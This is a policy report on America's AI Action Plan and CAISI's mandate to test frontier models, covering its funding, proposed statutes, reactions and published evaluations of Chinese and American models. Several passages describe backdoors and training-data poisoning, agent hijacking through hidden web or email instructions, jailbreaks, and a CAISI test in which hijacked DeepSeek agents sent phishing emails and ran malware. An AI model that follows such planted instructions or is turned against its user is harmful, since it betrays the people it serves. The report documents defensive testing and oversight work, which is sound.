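# America's AI Action Plan and CAISI's mandate to test frontier AI models

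## What does the Action Plan ask CAISI to do, and with what force?

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump White House published on 23 July 2025, recommends more than 90 federal actions on artificial intelligence (AI). Most aim to speed up the building, use and export of American AI, partly by removing regulation. A smaller group concerns testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, for risks to national security. That testing falls mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards.

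### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI predates the Action Plan. President Joe Biden established it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*, NBC News Clone's reworked copy of an NBC story. The article counts the institute among the few federal bodies dedicated to overseeing AI. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the institute's original work as understanding and defining the risks of AI systems and offering guidance on mitigating them. Biden had set out the wider policy in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI.

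Donald Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148 (notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or revise those actions where necessary, according to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The new order also gave the president's advisers on science, on AI and crypto, and on national security 180 days to produce an action plan (Benton Institute, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*). The plan came out on 23 July, one day after the deadline.

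In the meantime Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already rewritten the office's job. On 3 June 2025 he announced that the institute would become CAISI. His reason, in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would no longer face such limits. CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, keep commercial systems secure to national-security standards, and act as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. Lutnick gave it six tasks:

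- Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
- Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
- Assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI, the adoption of foreign AI, and the state of international competition.
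- Look for security holes and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, including backdoors (hidden behavior that a secret trigger sets off).
- Develop methods and run evaluations together with the defense, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.
- Represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and work for US dominance of international AI standards.

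CAISI keeps more of the old institute than Lutnick's rhetoric suggests. Its first two tasks continue the institute's earlier work of measuring risks, publishing guidance, and testing models with the developers' consent. The office stayed inside NIST. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also continued, although the parties later renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's directives and the plan, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports.

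The statement dropped the office's open-ended brief to define the risks of AI, and it uses the word "safety" only in the office's old name. A focus on demonstrable risks probably gives lower priority to dangers that researchers expect from future models but cannot yet show in a test. Most of the added tasks concern other countries. CAISI now had to study foreign AI as a security threat and as competition, and to argue against other governments' rules. That last task is an odd fit for a testing office, since the people who measure a product's risks must also advocate for its access to foreign markets.

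Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In a statement included in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an advocacy group welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competitiveness. The task list supports the advocacy group's reading on the narrow question of whether government experts would still test American models for dangerous capabilities. Carvao's point concerns the purpose of that testing, and Lutnick's own words support it.

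### The national-security section

The plan has three pillars. "Accelerate AI Innovation" covers deregulation, openly released models, worker training, research and the government's own use of AI. "Build American AI Infrastructure" covers data centers, the power grid, chip factories and cybersecurity. "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" combines exports of American AI to allies with tighter controls on what rivals can buy. Frontier-model testing falls under the third pillar and is the second-to-last of the plan's 30 headings.

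The White House justifies the testing by arguing that America leads in AI, so dangerous capabilities should appear first in American models, and the risks found there are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". On this reasoning, a test is worth running even if the developer is careful and nobody misuses the model at home, because the government learns what to defend against next. If foreign models catch up, testing American ones gives less warning, and examining the foreign ones directly matters more. The plan then recommends four actions.

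**Testing with developers.** CAISI is to lead evaluations of frontier systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers", with help from agencies that have expertise in cyber risks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan lists these dangers without examples, and they differ a good deal:

- *Cyberattacks.* In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems and applications on its own. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the company had shared it with 50 organizations, which were using it to find and patch holes in their software. An attacker could use the same skill to break into a hospital or a power company.
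- *Chemical weapons.* A model might coach an amateur past the points at which attempts to make a nerve agent usually fail.
- *Biological weapons.* A model might help someone assemble a dangerous virus, or disguise an order for its DNA so that the supplier's screening misses it.
- *Radiological weapons.* These spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, as a "dirty bomb" does. A model might advise on which industrial or medical source to steal.
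- *Nuclear weapons.* Here the likelier user is a state, which might want help with weapon design or uranium enrichment.
- *Explosives.* A model might explain how to build a bomb from goods on open sale.

In all of these areas, the evaluator has to work out how much the model adds to what the same person could do with a search engine and a textbook. A model that recites public facts about anthrax is a much smaller problem than one that can diagnose why an experiment went wrong. The plan also mentions "novel security vulnerabilities", meaning weaknesses in AI systems themselves. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker plants doctored material in a developer's training data so that the finished model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose.

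**Assessing adversaries' AI.** CAISI is also to lead, with national-security agencies, an assessment of what could go wrong when American companies and infrastructure operators use AI from rival countries. Suppose a utility builds its maintenance software on a free Chinese model. A backdoor might make the model write insecure code only when a prompt mentions a certain type of control equipment, so ordinary testing would miss it. Foreign influence could be subtler, such as an assistant that slants its answers about Taiwan. The same action covers the relative capabilities of American and adversary systems, the spread of foreign AI and the state of international competition, in wording taken almost unchanged from Lutnick's third and fourth tasks. For this part of the mandate, the plan mostly added the support of the president's advisers to what Commerce had announced seven weeks before.

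**Recruiting researchers.** The Action Plan calls on federal agencies, including NIST and CAISI, to "prioritize" hiring leading AI researchers so that the government can keep up. It sets no hiring target or pay scale, which matters because CAISI competes with AI companies for the same people.

**Maintaining the tests.** The Action Plan says that CAISI, national-security agencies and research institutions should build national-security evaluations and update them as necessary. Updates are needed because models improve, and a test that every new model passes no longer distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones. The plan repeats this recommendation word for word under the next heading, on biosecurity, where the concern is that AI could open new ways to synthesize pathogens.

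None of these four actions requires CAISI to publish its findings. They also don't include the word "unclassified", which Lutnick had used in June to describe CAISI's evaluations.

### CAISI's other tasks

Counting the repeated sentence twice, 17 of the plan's recommended actions name CAISI. Those outside the national-security and biosecurity sections range widely:

- *Chinese models and propaganda.* CAISI should study whether frontier models from China follow Communist Party talking points and censorship and, "as appropriate", publish the results. In CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an annotated edition by researchers at a Washington think tank, Michael Depp called this a great first step and wanted the government to go further, by supporting people who retrain such models to remove the censorship.
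- *Evaluation guidance.* NIST, including CAISI, should publish guidelines that help federal agencies test AI systems for their own purposes and for compliance with existing law. CAISI should also host meetings of agencies and researchers on evaluation methods at least twice a year.
- *Data-center security.* The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI, should write technical standards for data centers that can withstand attack by the most capable states.
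- *Incident response.* NIST and CAISI should work with industry so that the teams who respond to cyber incidents can also handle failures of AI systems. Revised federal playbooks would have security officers consult CAISI as appropriate.
- *Protecting AI from theft and attack.* CAISI should help developers guard their work against hackers and insiders, and assist the Department of Homeland Security with a new center for sharing information about AI threats.
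- *Research.* CAISI should join a Defense Department research program on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control and robustness, and help run a hackathon to test AI systems.
- *Intelligence.* CAISI should help gather and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, and advise on a standard for trustworthy AI in the intelligence agencies.

The intelligence work makes some sense for a standards office. Vivek Chilukuri pointed out in the CNAS edition that intelligence agencies typically look abroad while Commerce looks at home, and that the government rarely combines what they learn.

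CAISI has less authority than the length of the list suggests. It leads or hosts only four of the 17 actions: the two kinds of national-security evaluation, the study of Chinese propaganda and the twice-yearly meetings. In the rest, it shares the work or another agency is in charge. The meetings are its only task with a fixed frequency, so they are the easiest to check.

### What force the mandate has

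Every list of actions in the plan is headed "Recommended Policy Actions". Lawyers who advised companies on the plan also read it as recommendations. McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) calls the plan's contents nonbinding policy goals, and Lazzarotti, in *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*, notes that it introduces no new laws or regulatory mandates and relies on existing authorities.

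Cooperation is therefore optional for developers. A company that declines to let CAISI test its model breaks no rule in the plan. The plan creates no license requirement and gives CAISI no power to demand access, impose a fine or delay a release, whatever the test results. It carries more weight inside the government, because three of the president's senior advisers (Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio) signed it and agency heads answer to the president. Even so, agencies can easily postpone a recommendation that has no deadline.

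The Action Plan does propose binding requirements elsewhere. It would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and it calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It would also restrict federal contracts for large language models to developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". The White House could have made CAISI testing a condition of federal contracts too, but did not. Trump also had a stronger instrument available, the executive order. On the day the plan came out, he signed Executive Order 14318, which revoked a Biden order on AI infrastructure, according to CounselStack. He signed no order on frontier-model testing until June 2026.

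### Money, staff and a basis in law

The plan could not fund CAISI, because only Congress can appropriate money. For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion. The explanatory statement that went with the funding, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI. CAISI's part was therefore capped at about half of one percent of NIST's budget. IFP, a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and considers that too little for the tasks in the plan. There is no reliable public count of CAISI's staff.

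The administration did not really dispute that the office was short of money. At a House hearing on the plan in January 2026, Kratsios said "CAISI can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In April, a group of House members asked appropriators to fully fund NIST's AI work in the next fiscal year (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026).

CAISI also has no statute of its own. The commerce secretary changed its name and tasks by announcement in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A statute would make the office harder to redirect or close, and members of Congress proposed at least four texts in 2026 that would establish it in law.

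The bill known to have advanced furthest is from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would write CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032. Obernolte called that sum insufficient. He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right figures. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more money but worried about endangering the bill's later progress. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the funds each year.

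*Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a broader discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), also has a section on CAISI. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy site, gives CAISI's funding under the draft as $100 million a year for three years. But the draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). That ties a fairly uncontroversial office to one of the most contested questions in American AI policy, and the unanimous committee vote suggests that CAISI would have a better chance in a bill of its own.

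In the House, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, opened a broader bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026), with a section on the center. The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create the center along with a consortium of outside organizations. It would also extend NIST's special authority to hire technical experts through 2035, according to a summary of the bill (congress.wiki, 2026). The summary describes most of the bill's activities, including testing, as voluntary. Passing the bill would therefore give CAISI a firmer legal basis but not much more power over developers.

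The last known step for any of these texts is committee approval in June. The next year's funding was also late. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its fiscal 2027 funding bills on 12 November 2026, six weeks after that fiscal year began.

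## How does testing fit a plan to deregulate AI, and how was it received?

America's AI Action Plan places few demands on developers, which fits its main purpose. Under its first heading, "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", it argues that AI is too important to smother in federal or state bureaucracy so early.

### The deregulatory measures

The White House recommends changes to rules, funding, enforcement and purchasing:

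- The White House science office would ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI. The budget office would work with every agency to revise or repeal rules, guidance and even interagency agreements that "unnecessarily hinder" its development or use.
- Agencies with AI-related money to hand out would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where the state's rules might make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, would examine whether state AI laws get in the way of its own duties.
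- Officials would review every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency, opened under Biden, looking for legal theories that unduly burden AI innovation. They would also go back over the FTC's final orders and settlements and try to change or cancel the burdensome ones.
- NIST would strike misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and managing the risks of AI systems.
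- Federal purchasing guidelines would gain the rule against "top-down ideological bias" in large language models. Trump signed an order to this effect alongside the plan, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025).

The purchasing rule is an odd item in a program of deregulation, because it gives developers a new condition to meet.

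The measures aimed at states were weaker than they looked. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, found almost no AI-related federal funding to withhold and doubted that the FCC had the power to override state laws broadly. A week after the release, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called both measures "pretty niche" and said that the real solution required Congress (CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025)). States were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' midterm victory.

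### Why the administration saw no conflict

At the CSIS event, Kratsios also argued that the Biden administration had made almost every decision out of fear of hypothetical risks. He said the government still had a duty to find out whether AI could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, but that such evaluations must not become the "dominant driving force" of AI policy.

Part of his case for government testing was that the national laboratories employ people with the necessary expertise. Checking a model for biological risk requires someone who knows the field to try to get dangerous answers out of it. He also saw a measurement problem, since nobody yet knows how to turn that manual probing into a standard test that works across countries, and measurement is NIST's specialty. The methods could have ordinary commercial uses too, such as helping a financial firm make sure a model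 won't leak client data.

On this view, voluntary testing is not regulation, because the developer still decides when to release a model. Rules about particular harms belong with the agencies that already know each industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical diagnostics and the Transportation Department for cars.

The government did need more information about AI labs. Dean Ball, who drafted most of the plan at the White House science office, later said that working there had not taught him "tremendously more" about what goes on inside them (The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*). Kratsios overstated the contrast with Biden when he said Biden's order set "weird, arbitrary limits" around testing. The order gave nobody the power to block a release, but it did require developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety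 tests, a requirement the Trump administration dropped.

### What can the government do with a bad result?

If CAISI finds, a week before launch, that a new model can help an amateur make a nerve agent, it can't delay the launch, but it can tell the developer. Most developers would probably add safeguards or wait, since no company wants a chemical attack traced to its product. CAISI can also warn the agencies that would have to respond to an attack. If the danger is a cyberattack, software makers can start patching.

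Officials can also pressure the company informally. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) pointed out that AI companies out of favor with the administration could lose government contracts and influence over policy. A company can't appeal against this kind of pressure or know in advance what will satisfy the officials. By June 2026 Ball himself was arguing that nominally voluntary testing had become an involuntary approval regime, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*.

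This works badly if the developer disputes the finding, or accepts it but fears that a rival will release first. It also depends on how quickly people can build a defense, since a software company may patch a hole in days but a new vaccine takes far longer.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are the hardest case because the developer can't withdraw them once they are released. The plan encourages such models and leaves the decision to release them "fundamentally up to the developer". The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, saw a tension between that policy and the plan's own call for research on controlling AI. Its *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025) warned that free sharing could give Chinese labs and military bodies increasingly powerful models, and asked for a serious discussion of the limits of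 openness.

Making the tests compulsory would solve only part of the problem. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations before release. Under the proposal, CAISI still could not block a model, and developers could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allowed, which is a serious weakness for an office this small. Carvao, in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, wanted Congress to define which frontier systems need evaluation and for which risks, set time limits for reviews, and require some public reporting.

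Voluntary testing is a decent substitute for regulation when the government doesn't know what risks are coming, but it works poorly when the government knows about a risk and the developer won't act on it. How much this matters depends on how often developers would ignore a serious warning. The public is unlikely to find that out, because CAISI doesn't have to publish its results.

### Relief among the policy institutes

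Ball had expected critics on every side to attack the plan for giving risk too much or too little attention. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said that the good reception surprised him, and that it gave the plan prestige inside the administration and attracted officials who wanted to help carry it out. Low expectations probably helped. *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, said observers had expected that the plan would not make even a token mention of AI's dangers.

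Bullock put the national-security evaluations first among his ten highlights. He thought both parties should want the government to have the "personnel, expertise, and authorities" to guard against these risks, though the plan calls only for personnel and expertise.

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) were pleased to see so many mentions of CAISI, whose survival had been in doubt until a month and a half earlier. They also found more gaps in the plan than most. Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien wanted Congress to fund CAISI properly and noted its lack of a statute. Jenny Marron observed that the three executive orders issued with the plan all promoted AI development, and asked whether the security measures would get orders too. Oscar Delaney thought the plan included too little on transparency from American developers, whose internal models may be ahead of anything their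 rivals have, and suggested legal protection for whistleblowers. A test tied to public release may therefore come too late, because a company may use a dangerous model internally for months before it launches anything.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised the plan for increasing oversight without imposing firm rules, but was concerned that it targeted state safeguards (Iyer 2025, *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*). His colleague Nonnecke, in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, likened the proposed system of AI evaluations to FDA approvals. That comparison makes the plan sound stronger than it is, since the FDA can keep a drug off the market.

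The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had a similar mix of approval and doubt. In *Noteworthy* (2025), CNAS's annotated edition of the plan, Caleb Withers hoped White House backing would help CAISI recruit and work with industry. Janet Egan welcomed government help in protecting developers' models from theft, but thought mandatory security requirements might eventually be necessary. By November, CNAS (2025) was calling the status quo insufficient, with technical expertise concentrated in a handful of companies and the government trying to catch up.

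The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had fewer complaints. Its *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) endorsed close work with developers on emerging threats, and its main concern was whether the plan would be carried out. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the institute, wanted Congress to act because a later administration could easily undo much of what Trump had done.

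Groups concerned with extreme risks objected that the plan did not discuss artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that the plan was a "missed opportunity" to talk about humans losing control of AI systems. Kratsios responded to this sort of criticism at CSIS by saying that the government should work on existential risk, but as one task in a document that covers 90 others.

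### What the developers said

Anthropic gave the most detailed response of any developer in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, which welcomed CAISI's role and urged more investment in it, citing worrying improvements in capabilities relevant to biological weapons. Anthropic, whose own models CAISI was to test, thought voluntary testing was not enough by itself. It also wanted basic transparency requirements, including public reporting on safety tests and capabilities, and said the plan should have done more to establish them. It preferred a single national standard to a patchwork of state laws, but opposed blocking state laws if the federal government failed to act.

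OpenAI said much less. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote on LinkedIn that the plan would "fuel growth, opportunity, and innovation for everyone, everywhere", according to a magazine article excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *Trump's Big Beautiful L.L.M*. The company did not answer the magazine's request for comment.

The day after the plan's release, the White House published about 50 statements praising it in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). Meta liked the "right regulatory environment" for investment, xAI welcomed the removal of regulatory barriers, and the Oil and Gas Workers Association looked forward to more drilling. Only the Business Software Alliance mentioned CAISI by name, as a source of standards and evaluation tools. Industry's enthusiasm for the plan is therefore weak evidence that companies wanted their models tested.

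In October 2025, after Trump's AI adviser David Sacks criticized Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the company's public support for the plan as proof that it agreed with the administration on much of AI policy.

### The critics

In the days before the plan's release, more than 90 labor, consumer, environmental and civil-rights groups launched a rival "People's AI Action Plan". The AI Now Institute, a research group that helped lead the effort, charged that "Big Tech interests" had written the White House plan. The rival plan mostly stated aims, such as shared prosperity and a sustainable future, and left detailed policies to the member groups. After the release, Robert Weissman repeated the charge that industry had written the White House plan in Public Citizen's *Trump's AI Action Plan Serves Big Tech, Not the American People*, and argued that good regulation helps innovation.

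Industry tried to shape the plan. *USA AI action plan raises concerns over people's rights amid regulatory rollback* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025) cites figures from the nonprofit Issue One showing that eight of the largest tech companies had spent $36 million on lobbying so far that year. The administration replies that anyone could contribute. Kratsios said the request for comments drew 10,000 responses, from Hollywood stars and civil-society groups as well as AI companies, and Ball recalled hearing from groups representing dairy farmers.

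The number of comments doesn't show whose advice the White House took. On testing, at least, industry wasn't the only influence. IAPS's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* lists CAISI-led evaluations among the institute's own recommendations that made it into the plan. In 2026 Ball joined OpenAI to build a policy team (The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*). The move reveals little about what he wrote a year earlier, though critics of the revolving door may dislike it.

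The more serious complaint was that the plan did too little to protect the public. In Iyer's collection, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had signed the People's plan, faulted the White House for largely ignoring how AI could harm people, although he liked its support for AI evaluations. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union worried about biased systems in employment, education, health care and policing. CAISI's national-security tests check whether AI can help with weapons and cyberattacks, so they would not detect a program that wrongly rejects job applicants. Kratsios would leave such cases to existing regulators, but that answer is less convincing because the plan also reopens the AI cases of the FTC, whose work spans industries.

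Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected to the rule on ideological bias on free-speech grounds. Walsh argued that the government may choose what it buys but may not use contracts to control what a company's products tell everyone else. Withers, at CNAS, thought the term "top-down" was important because a model can pick up a political slant from its training data without anyone intending it. Withers still thought civil servants would have a hard job applying the rule.

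Critics of the plan's approach to state laws could cite the Senate's 99 to 1 vote earlier that July to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen accused the White House of holding states "hostage" through their funding, and Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports complained that nobody could tell which laws counted as burdensome.

Defenders replied that the plan was much milder than the moratorium, since it promised not to interfere with "prudent laws". Bullock thought it sensible to discourage state rules that would make federal grants less effective. Kratsios argued that a patchwork of laws hurts startups most, because they can't afford the lawyers that big companies can. Cara Labrador of IAPS shared the worry about a patchwork, but objected to cutting funds to states that had acted where there was no federal law.

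That left the matter with Congress. The draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan would temporarily override state AI laws and require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to set comprehensive rules for AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

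## What did developers agree to, and what did CAISI test?

By May 2026 CAISI had announced testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The public has seen little of the testing done under these agreements. Most of what CAISI has published about particular models concerns Chinese models, which it can usually download without asking permission.

### The agreements

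Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to sign agreements, in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after public release, and work with them on ways to measure and reduce risks. It would also suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the two memoranda of understanding as not legally binding.

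Little is known about what the later renegotiation changed. A spokesperson told Axios in May 2026 only that the partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The public descriptions of the agreements give a rough idea. In 2024 the institute emphasized safety research, while in 2026 CAISI emphasized national security and the state of international competition. Both descriptions include joint research and access to models before and after release.

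The other three developers joined on 5 May 2026. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is the fullest public account of the terms. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts that CAISI convenes from across government. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which probably matters most for subjects such as nuclear weapons, where the test questions may be secret.

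No other developer appears to have joined by early December 2026, and none of the five appears to have left. The evidence for this is thin, because NIST's list of the office's news shows no such change but also omits the May agreements. Meta is not among the announced signatories.

The office has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, evaluate AI at the purchasing stage, and it signed a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for judging the risks of AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). None of these gives the office access to another developer's unreleased models.

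### What remains private

The texts of the testing agreements do not appear to be public. NIST's summaries leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the agreements, such as how long before a launch CAISI receives a model and whether the developer may withhold one. It is also unclear whether CAISI needs a company's consent to publish results.

Developers sign testing agreements voluntarily, and a long partnership doesn't guarantee access to the next model. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give UK AISI its new Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Only selected US organizations could use the model at that point. UK AISI, which had tested earlier Anthropic systems alongside CAISI, would get this one later, too late to influence the safeguards at launch.

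### How an evaluation works

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) provides the best public view of the office's methods. It reports on a Chinese model but also explains how CAISI tested the American models in the comparison. CAISI reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so it did not need its own copies. For tasks that take many steps, it connected each model to the same basic software for using tools and set the same limit on how much text each could process. Without that limit, a model might score higher just because the tester paid for more attempts.

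CAISI measured capabilities and safeguards separately. It tested capabilities on versions of the American models without their "system-level" safeguards, such as separate filters that block dangerous requests. To test the safeguards, it tried to get past the filters on the versions that the public gets.

Testers want the unfiltered version because a refusal reveals little about ability. A model that declines to write code that breaks into a browser may be unable to write it, or may only be blocked from doing so. The difference matters because safeguards can fail. Users find jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and someone who steals the model can run it without the filters. Testing without filters shows roughly how bad such a failure would be, while testing with them shows how hard it is to cause one.

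Even these capability scores may be too low, because CAISI left in place the "model-level" safeguards, which are the refusals developers train into the model itself. NIST's mention of "removed" safeguards suggests that some confidential tests are run without them.

### From a finding to a fix

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user, is one of the few products for which the public can follow CAISI's work from test to repair. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and this kind of product may follow them instead of the user's. Security researchers call this agent hijacking, and ordinary chatbots are mostly not vulnerable to it.

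OpenAI had worked with CAISI for more than a year on testing its models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The two then extended the work to product security, including red-teaming of ChatGPT Agent, in which testers attack a system as a real adversary would. The testers found new vulnerabilities and OpenAI fixed them quickly, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI CAISI UK AISI Partnership Strengthens AI Security Through Joint Red-Teaming* (2025). OpenAI published its own account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, on 12 September 2025.

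Anthropic published a similar post that day, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The company had given both institutes access to its systems at various stages of development. According to eWeek, the testers also received non-public configurations, internal security information and data on the classifiers that screen conversations, and Anthropic changed its defenses in response to their findings.

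NIST credits CAISI's research and evaluations, done with UK AISI, for "concrete security improvements" at both companies. All of these accounts originate with the participants, who have reason to present the work as a success. Still, a fixed vulnerability is a fairly tangible result.

### The first DeepSeek assessment

CAISI's first big public evaluation covered models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had spread quickly since the release of R1 in January 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, summarizes the results. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other agencies.

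The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every capability benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.

CAISI also tested the models' security by trying to hijack agents in a simulated environment. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as those based on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malware. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

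CAISI also tested political content. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The security gap is too large to dismiss as noise. The claim that DeepSeek lagged on cost is weaker, since it rests on one American model that was 35% cheaper on average for similar performance. NIST also reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had grown nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but that count starts in the month R1 made the company famous. Lutnick went well beyond the measurements when he said the report showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Businesses could still use the findings, and in a June letter Senator Budd's office (2026) praised CAISI's published work on DeepSeek for helping developers and companies avoid unsafe Chinese platforms.

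### Kimi K2 Thinking

In December 2025 CAISI published a shorter assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI ran the model on eight benchmarks and compared it with GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss and the earlier DeepSeek models. Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but it trailed the leading American models in agentic work. It solved 40% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. In one math competition it narrowly beat every other model in the comparison.

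CAISI called Kimi only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and math, but its cyber results were more mixed. The two models tied on Cybench, but Kimi scored 50.5% on the other cyber benchmark, CVE-Bench, compared with 36.7% for V3.1.

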